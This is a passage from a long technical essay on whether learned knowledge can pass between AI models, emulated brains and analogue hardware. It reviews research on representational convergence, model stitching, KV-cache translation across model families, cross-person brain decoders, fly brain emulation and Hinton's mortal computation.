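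In a September 2026 reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues) argued that this comparison had mixed up two differences between the measures. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on the size of every relation. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest total length of links, then counted the links that the two trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also tended to grow with the models' capability.

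They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. At one setting, a link that was 10% longer in one network than the other counted for only about 39% of a full match. This cut the score for shared neighbours to 39.2% of its original value and the score for shared tree links to 34.9%. A stricter setting cut both to below 6%. Stricter rules always lower the scores, but the growth with capability also flattened, which is more informative. Networks seem to converge much more on which things are related than on how far apart they are.

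This correction is useful, but the tree may capture less global structure than it appears to. A tree of this kind always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so the two measures necessarily overlap. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairings.

There is much less evidence on whether architecture affects convergence. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared four small language models from four companies. Three read text from left to right, and the fourth, Google's FLAN-T5, has an encoder that reads in both directions. Similarity in the middle layers, measured by CKA, was 0.16–0.42 among the three left-to-right models, but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. By this measure, architectural family predicted similarity better than company or training data did.

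I would not rely much on this result, and neither does its author. Mutual nearest neighbours gave overlapping ranges for the two groups, 0.19–0.43 and 0.10–0.40. CKA also gave untrained copies of two of the models much higher similarity scores (0.81–0.82) than the trained versions (0.013–0.015), even though the untrained copies had learned nothing. The comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, and raw CKA is least reliable when the sample is this small relative to the width of the networks.

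Yudkowsky's "hump" is his guess that AIs would become more opaque to one another before sharing got easier. Among these models, the more capable ones had more similar neighbours, which is the opposite trend. But two networks can have similar neighbours and still be unable to use each other's states, so the guess needs a more direct test.

### Stitching two models together

Stitching is such a test. Researchers run the early layers of one model, translate the resulting state, and let the later layers of another model finish the job. The simpler the translation that works, the more alike the two models' states must have been. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used an affine map, which multiplies the state by a table of numbers and adds a fixed list:

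$$h_A \mapsto h_A P + b$$

$h_A$ is the state of model A, with $d_A$ numbers. The table $P$ has $d_A$ rows and $d_B$ columns, so $h_A P$ has $d_B$ numbers, as many as a state of model B. If $h_A = (1, 2)$, the rows of $P$ are $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, and $b = (0, 1, 0)$, then $h_A P = (1, 2, 4)$ and the translated state is $h_A P + b = (1, 3, 4)$.

To fit the map, the researchers ran the same text through both models and adjusted $P$ and $b$ until A's translated states matched B's real states as closely as possible. They fitted a map in the other direction at the same time and penalised the pair if translating a state to the other model and back did not return roughly the original state. This is close to what Yudkowsky imagined for his two AIs and their apple.

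The researchers stitched a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The table gives each model's loss in predicting the next word, where lower is better:

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller starts, larger finishes | Larger starts, smaller finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
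| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models still predict text reasonably well, so the two models' states have a lot in common. But no combination did better than the smaller model alone. A larger model that continues from a smaller model's states can't recover distinctions missing from those states.

Chen and colleagues also used the maps to move three kinds of object that researchers build from a model's internal states:

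- A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's states. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model did about as well on the larger one's translated states as a probe trained on the larger model directly.
- A steering vector is a direction in a model's states that changes its behaviour when someone adds it. The researchers moved vectors that make Gemma reply in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to do better for languages that are more common. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.
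- A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, breaks a state down into a large set of simpler features, many of which people can interpret. A transferred dictionary did better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. Used as a starting point for further training, it cut the computing needed to reach a good dictionary by 30–50%.

The dictionaries lost quality partly because the map can reach only as many independent directions as the smaller model has. Quality also depended on the type of feature. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

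Every pair of models in these experiments came from one family, with the same training data and the same way of splitting text into tokens. The results therefore show that internal states can be translated fairly easily between models of different sizes, but give little evidence about models of different designs. They also don't show a model gaining a skill, because the larger Gemma model could already write in the languages that the steering vectors were used to produce.

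Cárdenas Piepereit tried something similar across model families, using a small trained network instead of the affine map. The network translated the sender's state for a question, and the translation counted as correct if, out of 20 candidates, it was closest to the receiver's own state for that question. It was correct 45–50% of the time for three pairs of left-to-right models. For the encoder of FLAN-T5, whose design differed most among the four models, it was correct 5% of the time, the same as guessing.

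The next step was to insert the translated state into the receiver while it wrote. Of the three pairs, only Qwen2 to Phi-3 showed an effect. The receiver's text resembled the right question in 7 of 30 attempts (23.3%), and never did when the inserted state came from the wrong question. Even then, the receiver usually did not answer the question, and only part of the topic carried over. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle, and a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals. Both pairs with Mistral-7B as the receiver failed completely, although their translated states had passed the matching test, so passing that test does not guarantee that a translated state will have a useful effect.

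### Sharing a model's working memory

A single state holds little of what a model has computed about a text. Most of it is in the key-value (KV) cache, which serves as the model's working memory of the text so far. For every token, each attention layer in a transformer stores a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best.

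Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had a sender and a receiver read the same question and then added the sender's cache to the receiver's. The two models may split the text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers, so the method first pairs up tokens that cover the same text, and pairs up layers starting from the last. Small trained networks then combine the two caches. At layer $n$, the receiver's cache $C_n$ becomes

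$$C_n + F_n(C_n, S_m)$$

where $S_m$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer and $F_n$ is the trained network. A switch in each layer determines whether to add anything there. The researchers trained only these extra parts, on 500,000 general examples, and left the weights of both models unchanged.

The method's reported average accuracy was 6.4–14.2 percentage points above that of the individual models on four multiple-choice tests. It was also 3.1–5.4 points more accurate than having the sender write out an analysis for the receiver to read, and about 2.5 times as fast. One sender was a version of Qwen3 that had not been trained to follow instructions and scored under 6% on every test alone. Its cache still helped the receiver about as much as the other senders' caches, so a cache can hold knowledge that the model fails to express in its answers.

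The control experiments make the result look less impressive as evidence of transfer. The receiver in all of them was Qwen3-0.6B, and the figures are averages over the same four tests:

| Receiver's setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the same data, with no sender | 41.5% |
| Combined with the cache of a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Combined with the cache of a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |
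| Own cache replaced by the translated cache of Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.7% |

Using a different model as the sender raised the receiver's score by 11 points, but using a copy of the receiver, which had no new knowledge to add, raised it by 9.4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra training and the second pass over the question, and only about 1.6 points come from the other model's contribution. The method also relies on the receiver's own processing of the question. As the last row shows, when the receiver was given only a translation of the sender's cache, it scored lower than it did with no help.

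The sender's abilities should matter more when it is much stronger than the receiver. Fu and colleagues found that the gains generally grew with the size of the sender, and did so faster than the gains from passing text. Larger receivers gained less because they already had more of the sender's knowledge.

### Caches across model families

In 2026 several groups worked on harder versions of the task, in which the receiver does not read the sender's text. Their methods all keep the weights of both models fixed and train only a translator.

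In August, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, gave each model half of the evidence needed to answer a question. Their translator condenses both caches into a small shared summary, and each position in the receiver's cache then draws what it needs from the summary. They tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on five sets of questions. The average score was 52.4, against 48.9 when the sender wrote a message and 49.8 for an earlier method of cache transfer. The averages for each pairing show little sign that a shared family helps:

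| | Qwen sender | Gemma sender | Llama sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen receiver | 51.2 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemma receiver | 43.0 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama receiver | 62.7 | 62.2 | 62.0 |

The scores depend almost entirely on the receiver. For the Qwen and Llama receivers, a sender of the same model was the least useful of the three. This counts against the matching hypothesis, which predicts that same-model pairs should stand out. But the comparison may be confounded, because each translator trained on the correct answers and Liu and colleagues did not test a receiver with the same training but no sender. If much of each score comes from that training, the choice of sender would make little difference whether or not the translation was good.

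Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, used a clearer standard. They compared the receiving model's accuracy when given a translated cache with its accuracy after reading the text itself. Across model families, their method averaged 57.6% accuracy, which was 95% of the accuracy from reading the text. The best earlier method they tested averaged 39.1%, and some scored close to zero. For example, Gemma's accuracy was 12.0% with a cache translated directly from Qwen, compared with 41.0% with the new method and 43.4% when it read the text.

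Part of their explanation is that one translation rule doesn't suit every token, so their system chooses among several translators for each one. The layer where the translated cache enters the receiver also matters. In an experiment with GPT-2, a middle layer worked best, because errors introduced early spread through all the later layers, while too few layers remained to correct errors introduced near the end. The researchers therefore also trained the system to keep the receiver's later states close to those it would have had after reading the text.

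Here too, sharing a model family gave no clear advantage. The Qwen receiver averaged 71.7% with a Qwen sender and 71.2% with a Llama sender, and the Gemma receiver did worse with its own model as the sender (38.1%) than with Llama (43.3%). Gemma was the least useful sender for all three receivers, including itself. As with subliminal learning, some models seem to be better senders than others, regardless of the receiver.

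In September, Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* that much of the difficulty comes from models splitting text into tokens differently. Qwen3 reads "unbelievable" as one token, while Mistral's Ministral splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". Matching tokens by position, such as the fifth token in one model to the fifth in the other, therefore soon pairs up different words, and the mismatch grows with the length of the text. On school arithmetic problems, an earlier method that matched tokens this way scored between 0.5% and 7% across six pairings of sender and receiver, compared with 86–95% when the receiver read the text itself. When the researchers instead matched tokens that end at the same character, the same method scored 43–87%.

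The researchers' own system, HeteroFold, scored 55–89% on these problems. Like stitching, it uses only affine maps, but each map draws on three of the sender's layers. They adjusted the maps until the receiver's attention behaved as it would have after reading the text, because an earlier method had produced caches that were numerically closer to the receiver's real ones but distorted its attention.

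They then tested the system on group decisions. Three or four models from different families each receive the same public facts and one private fact, and must pool what they know to find the right answer. There were 65 tasks, with 15 rounds of messages in each. Before any messages, the models chose correctly 11.5% of the time. Afterwards their average accuracy was:

| How the models communicated | Average accuracy |
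|---|---|
| Text | 29.2% |
| Translated caches, two earlier methods | 18.5% and 21.8% |
| Translated caches, HeteroFold | 30.6% |

The two earlier methods came from work on models of one family, and both did clearly worse than text even with the improved token matching. HeteroFold roughly equalled text, as its lead of 1.4 points is less than one task in 65. With long documents, the receiver still scored higher after reading the text itself in 22 of 24 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. The main advantage of the translated cache is speed. With a text of 32,768 tokens, it got the receiver ready to answer almost 11 times as fast as reading did.

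### Borrowing a skill and acquiring one

None of these cache experiments changed the receiver's weights. The translated cache gives the receiver another model's representation of a particular text, and it lasts only until the conversation ends. It is like a colleague's notes on a report, which can save a lot of reading but don't pass on the training the colleague used to understand the report.

The line is not perfectly sharp, because a cache also reflects what the sender knew before it read the text. The Qwen3 model that could not follow instructions helped the receiver answer general knowledge questions, and some of the facts may have come from the sender's weights. In that case the receiver uses the sender's knowledge, but the sender has to run again for each question. Without the sender, the share of the gap closed falls back to zero.

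Internal states can help improve the receiving model permanently if they are used during training, as Wang and colleagues did with their bridge between a transformer and a Mamba model. Someone could also store a translated steering vector and add it every time the receiving model runs, but that would change its behaviour fairly crudely. Chen and colleagues suggest that affine maps might one day transfer the weight changes made by low-rank fine-tuning from one model to another. That would pass on a skill directly, but they have not tried it.

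The experiments on sharing what a model has just read fit neither hypothesis very well. None of the models has a brain-like design, so such a design is not necessary for this kind of sharing. The results also count against the matching hypothesis, because pairs from different families did about as well as pairs of identical models once researchers had trained a good translator. The translator makes up for the differences between the models, but training one requires access to the internals of both. If each translator works in one direction between two particular models, ten models need 90 translators.

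These tests also covered a narrow range of designs. Every model that sent or received a cache was a transformer with at most 14 billion weights, and all of them store keys and values in much the same form. A machine that kept its working memory in some other way would have no cache to translate, and the failure with FLAN-T5's encoder suggests that even a moderate difference in design can make a simple translator fail. An AGI could probably exchange working memories with another that had the same general design, but these results don't show that it could do so with a machine of a very different design.

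## Emulated brains and the differences between individual brains

A copy of a human brain is about as close to the brain as an AGI could be. If someone scanned a person's brain in enough detail and ran it on a computer, the emulation should have that person's memories, skills and habits of thought. Emulations of two different people are the case where the brain hypothesis and the matching hypothesis make different predictions.

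### Training one emulation and copying it

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy that runs on emulated people, or ems. He assumes that ems probably run on digital hardware, at many different speeds, and that they are easy to copy into spare hardware. A new copy starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original, but the two begin to diverge as they have different experiences.

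Copying an em is the same operation as copying a network's weights, and it greatly reduces the training time needed per worker. If ten years of training produce a good engineer and an employer then makes a million copies, that comes to about five minutes of training per copy. Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little, presumably because they can train many ems and copy only the best. The copies also inherit the original's limits. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that after a few centuries of subjective time an em can no longer compete with younger ones.

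Hanson does not seem to assume that copies can pool what they learn later. In his scenario, "spurs" do most of the labor. A spur is a copy that starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires when the day is over. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they might have learned from their tasks is lost. It would not be lost if the original could absorb a spur's experience. Hanson also describes a sealed "safe" in which two spurs can share secrets, and which lets out only a single yes or no. One em can use it to show a second em that the second would agree if it knew the facts, but the second em gets only the conclusion, without the knowledge behind it.

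Ems that can't merge their learning could still teach each other quickly. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-year apprenticeship would take less than four days. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so the faster apprenticeship would save time but not much money.

### Why ems could not simply average their synapses

A synapse is a junction between two neurons, and its strength acts roughly like a weight in an artificial network. Averaging two networks combines the weights at matching positions, but two people's brains don't have the same number of positions. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that estimates of the number of neurons in the human neocortex vary between people by up to a factor of two, and that the number of distinct functional areas can also vary. Researchers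 can reorder the units of artificial networks to match them, but reordering neurons can't make two brains match if one has far more neurons than the other.

Two copies of one emulated brain start with the same neurons and synapses, so each synapse in one copy can be averaged with its counterpart in the other. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 1.0 when the copies separate. One copy learns Portuguese, which raises the strength to 1.4, while the other learns the violin, which leaves it at 1.0. The average is 1.2, so half the change is lost. Ilharco and colleagues combined fine-tuned networks by adding the changes to the original values, which here gives 1.4. But if learning the violin had lowered the strength to 0.7, the sum would be 1.1, which suits neither skill.

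Changes for different tasks interfered surprisingly little in Ilharco and colleagues' artificial networks. The same might be true of ems, especially if the copies had separated only that morning. But this might not last, because brains grow and prune connections as they learn, so each copy would gradually acquire synapses that the other lacks. Memories also move. Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out in *Coalescing Minds* that long-term memories form first in the hippocampus and gradually settle in the cortex. Two copies that learned the same thing a month apart might therefore hold it in different places.

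### Linking minds without merging them

Hanson suggests that emulated brains, or ems, could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. This would be simple in principle for two recent copies of one person, since each neuron has an exact counterpart that the computer could set to the same level of activity. For two different people, someone would first have to work out which patterns in one brain correspond to which in the other. Researchers faced the same task when they stitched language models together. Even a perfect match would transfer only what an em is thinking at that moment, not the skills behind the thought.

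Sotala and Valpola go further. They imagine an economist linked to a physicist, who could draw on the physicist's knowledge without knowing in advance which parts of it were useful. They propose three ways to make such a link:

- Surgeons could wire two brains together directly. The two halves of one brain communicate through 200–250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola think that linking two people would take at least millions of connections. One implant they cite had 96 electrodes.
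- Each person could have an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain, and the two extensions could connect to each other.
- Both people could become emulations, after which adding a connection between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other would be a matter of software.

Sotala and Valpola regard the shortage of connections as a problem of scale. The more interesting obstacle is that a connection has no meaning at first, because each area of the cortex has to learn from experience what the signals from another area predict. They therefore expect a brain and an exocortex to need at least days to grow together, more likely months or years.

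Some evidence suggests that brains can learn to read unfamiliar signals. When experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area developed visual representations. Adults can learn to use a device that turns camera images into touch on the tongue, and the sensation starts as a tickle but comes to feel like seeing. This suggests that a brain can learn to interpret new signals without a separate translator, whereas engineers had to train one for the language models that exchanged caches. A brain-like design might therefore help with transfer, but the useful property is the ability to keep learning from new inputs, which a machine could have without otherwise resembling a brain.

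Sotala and Valpola also suggest a standard interface for exocortices, which would work like a common language. Each person would spend a long time learning it once and could then link to any stranger who had also learned it, without needing a separate translator for each partner.

Sotala and Valpola's boldest idea is that someone could copy part of a digital brain into another, passing on memories and skills but leaving out desires and preferences. The evidence for this is much weaker. The tongue experiments show that a cortex can learn to use a new input, but not that a piece of one person's cortex would work inside another person's. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they pass over many details and that human brains did not evolve to merge easily. They borrow one answer from Shulman, who suggested that ems willing to be copied and deleted could test many methods on themselves and keep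 only the copies that came out well.

### How closely two brains correspond

Both proposals depend on how much any two brains have in common. Thobani and colleagues looked for the strictest rule that still translates one individual's neural responses into another's as accurately as possible. The strictest rule they tried roughly pairs individual neurons across the two brains, while a looser one predicts each neuron's response in the second brain from a weighted mixture of responses in the first.

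They first tried the rules on artificial networks that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Weighted mixtures predicted the units' outputs only moderately well. But the sums that the units compute before passing them through a curve turned out to be very nearly mixtures of one another. The researchers therefore undid the curve $s$, fitted a mixture, and applied the curve again:

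$$\hat{y} = s\big(A\,s^{-1}(x) + b\big), \qquad s(z) = \ln(1+e^{z})$$

Here $x$ is the first network's activity, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction for the second, and $A$ and $b$ define the fitted mixture. This rule did substantially better than a plain mixture. A far more flexible rule, a seven-layer neural network, did only slightly better than this one.

They then used recordings from 31 mice that had watched 118 different visual stimuli. Pairing neurons gave the worst predictions of a new mouse's responses, weighted mixtures did much better, and a version that allowed for the curve did best. In scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs, pairing again did poorly and weighted mixtures did best. Allowing for the curve made no noticeable difference in people, perhaps because the scans were too coarse to show its effect.

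The best rules also aligned responses from the same brain area while keeping responses from different areas apart. This supports Hanson's idea of matching area to area. But his method would need a fitted map for any two ems from different people, and the map would apply to patterns of activity, not directly to synapses.

The results may exaggerate how much individual neurons differ. The electrodes recorded only some of each mouse's neurons, so they may have missed a neuron's true counterpart. Each measurement in a human scan covers many neurons. Thobani and colleagues cite evidence that some single units respond alike in different individuals, and they expect the right rule for relating one brain to another to be stricter than one that lets all units mix freely. All of their data come from vision, where everyone must learn much the same task.

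Wiring varies between individuals even in brain regions used for learning. A fruit fly stores associations between smells and outcomes in a region called the mushroom body. In 2013 Sophie Caron and three colleagues traced the inputs of 200 of its main cells, the Kenyon cells, and found that each received an apparently random combination of smell channels. Later wiring maps showed some structure in these combinations, so the wiring is only partly random.

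Suppose that one fly has learned to avoid the smell of bananas through changes to synapses on the Kenyon cells that respond to it. In a second fly, the cells in the same positions respond to other smells, so copying the changes across would teach it to avoid the wrong smell, or no smell in particular. An experimenter would first have to find out which of the second fly's cells respond to bananas, probably by exposing it to the smell. It might then be simpler to repeat the original training, as Yudkowsky thought it usually would be for AIs.

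Other evidence also suggests that brains share a common plan but differ in detail. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the circuit that controls eye position in young zebrafish. Although its wiring came from a single fish, the model correctly predicted the typical spread of responses for each group of neurons in recordings from 20 fish. But other researchers found that first training a model on two other fish did not improve its modeling of one fish's brain activity. This was a single attempt, so a better method might still work. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left.

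### Moving a brain decoder from one person to another

Neuroscientists can already translate patterns of activity between people's brains, using methods known as functional alignment. Two people watch the same film or hear the same story in a scanner, and a computer works out which patterns in one brain correspond to which in the other. One well-known version, hyperalignment, treats each pattern as a point in a high-dimensional space and rotates one person's points until they lie as close as possible to the other's.

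Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, used a simpler form of alignment on four people. Each had spent ten hours in a scanner listening to stories. The researchers treated each person in turn as a newcomer and the other three as references. They trained a model on the references that predicts how every small block of the brain responds to a story's sounds or meanings. Then they aligned the newcomer to the references with a small set of shared stories or silent films. The prediction for the newcomer multiplies the two results:

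$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{ref}}\,\gamma$$

$\beta_{\text{ref}}$ predicts the references' responses from the story, and $\gamma$ converts their responses into the newcomer's. Suppose that during the shared stories, the activity of one spot in the newcomer's brain always equals half that of spot 1 in a reference brain plus twice that of spot 2. If the reference model predicts that the word "river" will raise activity by 3 in spot 1 and by 1 in spot 2, activity in the newcomer's spot should rise by 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5, even if the newcomer never heard the word in the scanner.

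The borrowed model was more accurate than one trained only on the same small amount of the newcomer's own data. It improved with more reference people and with more data from each. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that for decoding speech, collecting a lot of data from each person worked better than scanning more people, at least in a sample of eight people with 13.5 hours of data each.

 

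Decoders, which turn brain activity back into words or pictures, can move between people in the same way. In *Through their eyes*, researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from one person's scans. They aligned other people's scans to that person's using 952 images everyone had seen, then tested the same decoder on pictures not used in the alignment. Huth and Tang (2025) worked on moving a language decoder to a new person in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, because many people who have lost their speech also struggle to understand the stories that training requires. A framework from Wang (2025) maps everyone's scans into the internal space of a multilingual language model, and generalised well in recordings from 159 people across four languages. This is a little like Sotala and Valpola's standard interface, but works in only one direction.

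Brain implants record far more detail than scanners, but researchers usually adjust the decoder to each user. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a decoder that was first trained on 367 hours of recordings from people and monkeys. After further training on each user, it got 6.35% of words wrong for one person who was attempting to speak and 4.06% for another. We can't tell how much the recordings from other brains helped without comparing these error rates to those of a decoder that skipped the shared training. The review lists consistent performance across people as an unsolved problem.

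The clearest failure to transfer between people comes from recordings made with electrodes on the scalp. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested decoders of imagined speech on 482 ordered pairs of people, training on one person and testing on the other. No pair beat chance after correction for the number of tests, and aligning the recordings did not help. But the decoders were weak even for the people they had trained on, and in the best dataset they were right 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the signal was so faint, the failure is poor evidence that people's brains encode speech differently.

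These experiments transfer a decoder, a tool for reading brains, from one person to another, but not what the first person has learned. The results still bear on the two hypotheses, because general resemblance between brains was not enough. All the participants have human brains, yet a decoder generally needs a map fitted to the particular pair of people before it works on someone new. The map can be fairly simple, which suggests that translating thoughts between ems of different people would be difficult but not hopeless.

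### Where emulation stands

Nobody can yet test this on emulated people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The cost of tracing and checking one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to trace and check, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Storing the images of the brain would take 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

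Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Several laboratories have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and others have mapped the brain of a female fruit fly and the entire central nervous system of a male one. The male map covers about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

The best-known working model, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, uses the female map. It has more than 127,400 neurons, which is over 90% of the brain's total, the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain". The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses in the map, multiplied by one number that is the same for the whole brain. The researchers chose that number so that stimulating the neurons that taste sugar would make a neuron that extends the fly's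 mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. When they compared the model with experiments on feeding and grooming, 91% of its 164 predictions were correct.

According to The Decoder, Eon Systems built on this work for the embodied fly it announced in March 2026, but had not yet made the connection to the simulated body public. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

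Real flies learn from being rejected by a mate and from how past fights ended, and they copy one another's choices of mates and food. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Shiu and colleagues' model has no rule that changes connections with experience. The map and the one fitted number set the connection strengths, which then stay fixed. Eon's announcement does not mention learning.

Some fly models do involve training, but of a different kind. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted the properties of cell types in a model of the fly's visual system until it could detect motion. This training supplied values that the wiring map lacks, and the finished model does not keep learning. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a simulated fly that learned to walk and fly by trial and error and by imitating real flies, but its controller was an ordinary artificial network. So there is no direct evidence on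 whether learning can pass between brain copies, even for flies.

The scan used to create an em may also miss some of what the brain has learned. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but they reveal little about the molecules that help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. If learning changed the strength of a fly's synapses but not their number, a model built like Shiu and colleagues' would miss the change. Once an em exists as numbers, copying it is certain to preserve its skills, but it is still an open question whether the first scan would capture the skills of the person scanned. Nobody has shown that a scan can capture even one thing a fly has learned.

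## Brain-like analogue hardware

An emulated brain would be easy to copy because a computer would store it as numbers, whereas the original brain is harder to copy because what it has learned is part of its tissue. Geoffrey Hinton argues that a machine that computed the way tissue does would have the same problem. If he is right, the more a machine's hardware resembles the brain, the harder it will be to transfer what the machine has learned.

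Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that factories have to make digital chips very precisely, and the chips use a lot of energy, but exactly the same model can run on any of them. A machine that learns could instead run on less precise, very low-power analogue hardware. Its learning algorithm would adjust each device until it works, taking advantage of the device's quirks, so the resulting settings would suit only that device.

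Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". Digital copies of one model can train on thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He made the same case earlier in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, which CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises.

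The argument needs imitation to be slow, and it needs one device's settings to be useless on another.

### How slow imitation is

Speech is slow. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that human languages all convey about 39 bits a second, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely next syllables. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the 17 languages studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, and speakers of the denser languages produce fewer syllables a second.

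Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up 8 bits. The time needed to say them all aloud, without stopping to sleep, is

$$\frac{10^{12}\times 8\ \text{bits}}{39\ \text{bits per second}}\approx 2.05\times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}\approx 6{,}500\ \text{years}$$

A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second would move the same file in 80 seconds.

This comparison overstates the gap because the 39 bits measure how hard the next syllable is to predict, while the 8 bits are only the space the file gives each weight, however little that weight matters. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units behave identically, yet their files differ almost everywhere. This means that much of a file's content is not knowledge.

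A lesson also relies on what the listener already knows. A doctor who tells a colleague "appendicitis" has used five syllables, or 25 to 40 bits, and the colleague already knows the symptoms, the dangers and the usual operation. Copying weights sends everything, including what the receiver already knows, so a fairer comparison would count only what is new. Engineers can often store a new skill in an adapter with about 0.5% as many numbers as the model itself. For a trillion-weight model, saying the adapter's contents aloud would still take more than 30 years, though the bits in an adapter are not units of knowledge either.

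The other problem is that machines don't have to communicate at human speed. Wang and colleagues' Mamba receiver, which started from random weights, came close to its transformer sender on familiar kinds of text after 4 billion tokens. A person speaking four tokens a second would need about 32 years to say that many, while a machine writing 10,000 tokens a second would need less than five days. So imitation between analogue machines would be far slower and less complete than copying a file, but much faster than educating a person.

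### Loading weights onto an analogue chip

In a typical analogue chip, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. The input arrives as a voltage, the device passes a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and a shared wire adds up the currents from many devices. The chip therefore multiplies and adds where it stores the weights, which can save a great deal of energy because it doesn't have to move them.

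Factories can't make two analogue devices exactly alike. In the review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) conclude that engineers cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one piece of analogue hardware to another. They call this "mortal computation", a term from Hinton. The weights may also drift while the chip is running, in which case it needs recalibrating from time to time.

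Settings learned on one analogue chip can be less accurate on another chip than settings from software. Suppose a network needs a weight of 0.50, and the device on chip A delivers 0.04 more than its setting. Training on chip A will settle on 0.46. The matching device on chip B delivers 0.03 less than its setting, so copying 0.46 to it gives a weight of 0.43, which is 0.07 too low. Copying the software value of 0.50 would give 0.47, which is only 0.03 too low. If the errors on the two chips are independent and equally large, settings learned on one chip will typically be off by about 1.4 times as much on the other as settings from software.

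Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, tested how well training transfers between imperfect optical devices. In a simulation, a network trained with one such device in the training loop recognised 92.3% of handwritten digits, but its accuracy fell to 58.6% on devices with different random errors. A network trained in software, without reference to any device, lost less accuracy, falling from 97.4% to 69.1% on hardware with errors of the same size. The researchers also found that the network trained on a device was more sensitive to small changes in its settings.

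They then changed the training method so that each step finds the small change in the settings that would increase the error most, and adjusts the network to reduce the error at that point. This steers training towards settings that still work when they are slightly wrong. A network trained this way, again with a device in the loop, reached 96.1% and kept 95.2% when moved to other devices.

The researchers also measured the effect on a real chip that computes with light. They tested how one component responded to its control current and wrongly assumed that the others were identical. Ordinary software training gave 98% accuracy in theory and 80% on the chip, and accuracy fell as low as 7% as the temperature varied between 21 and 23 °C. With the robust method, accuracy on the chip was 97%.

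Simulations of much larger models also show heavy losses. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated chips with resistive memory one day after someone had loaded the weights. Their method involves no training. Instead, it rewrites each layer's calculation in a form that analogue errors damage less. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$, and for any fixed list of numbers $\mu$ and any two rotations $R_{\text{out}}$ and $R_{\text{in}}$,

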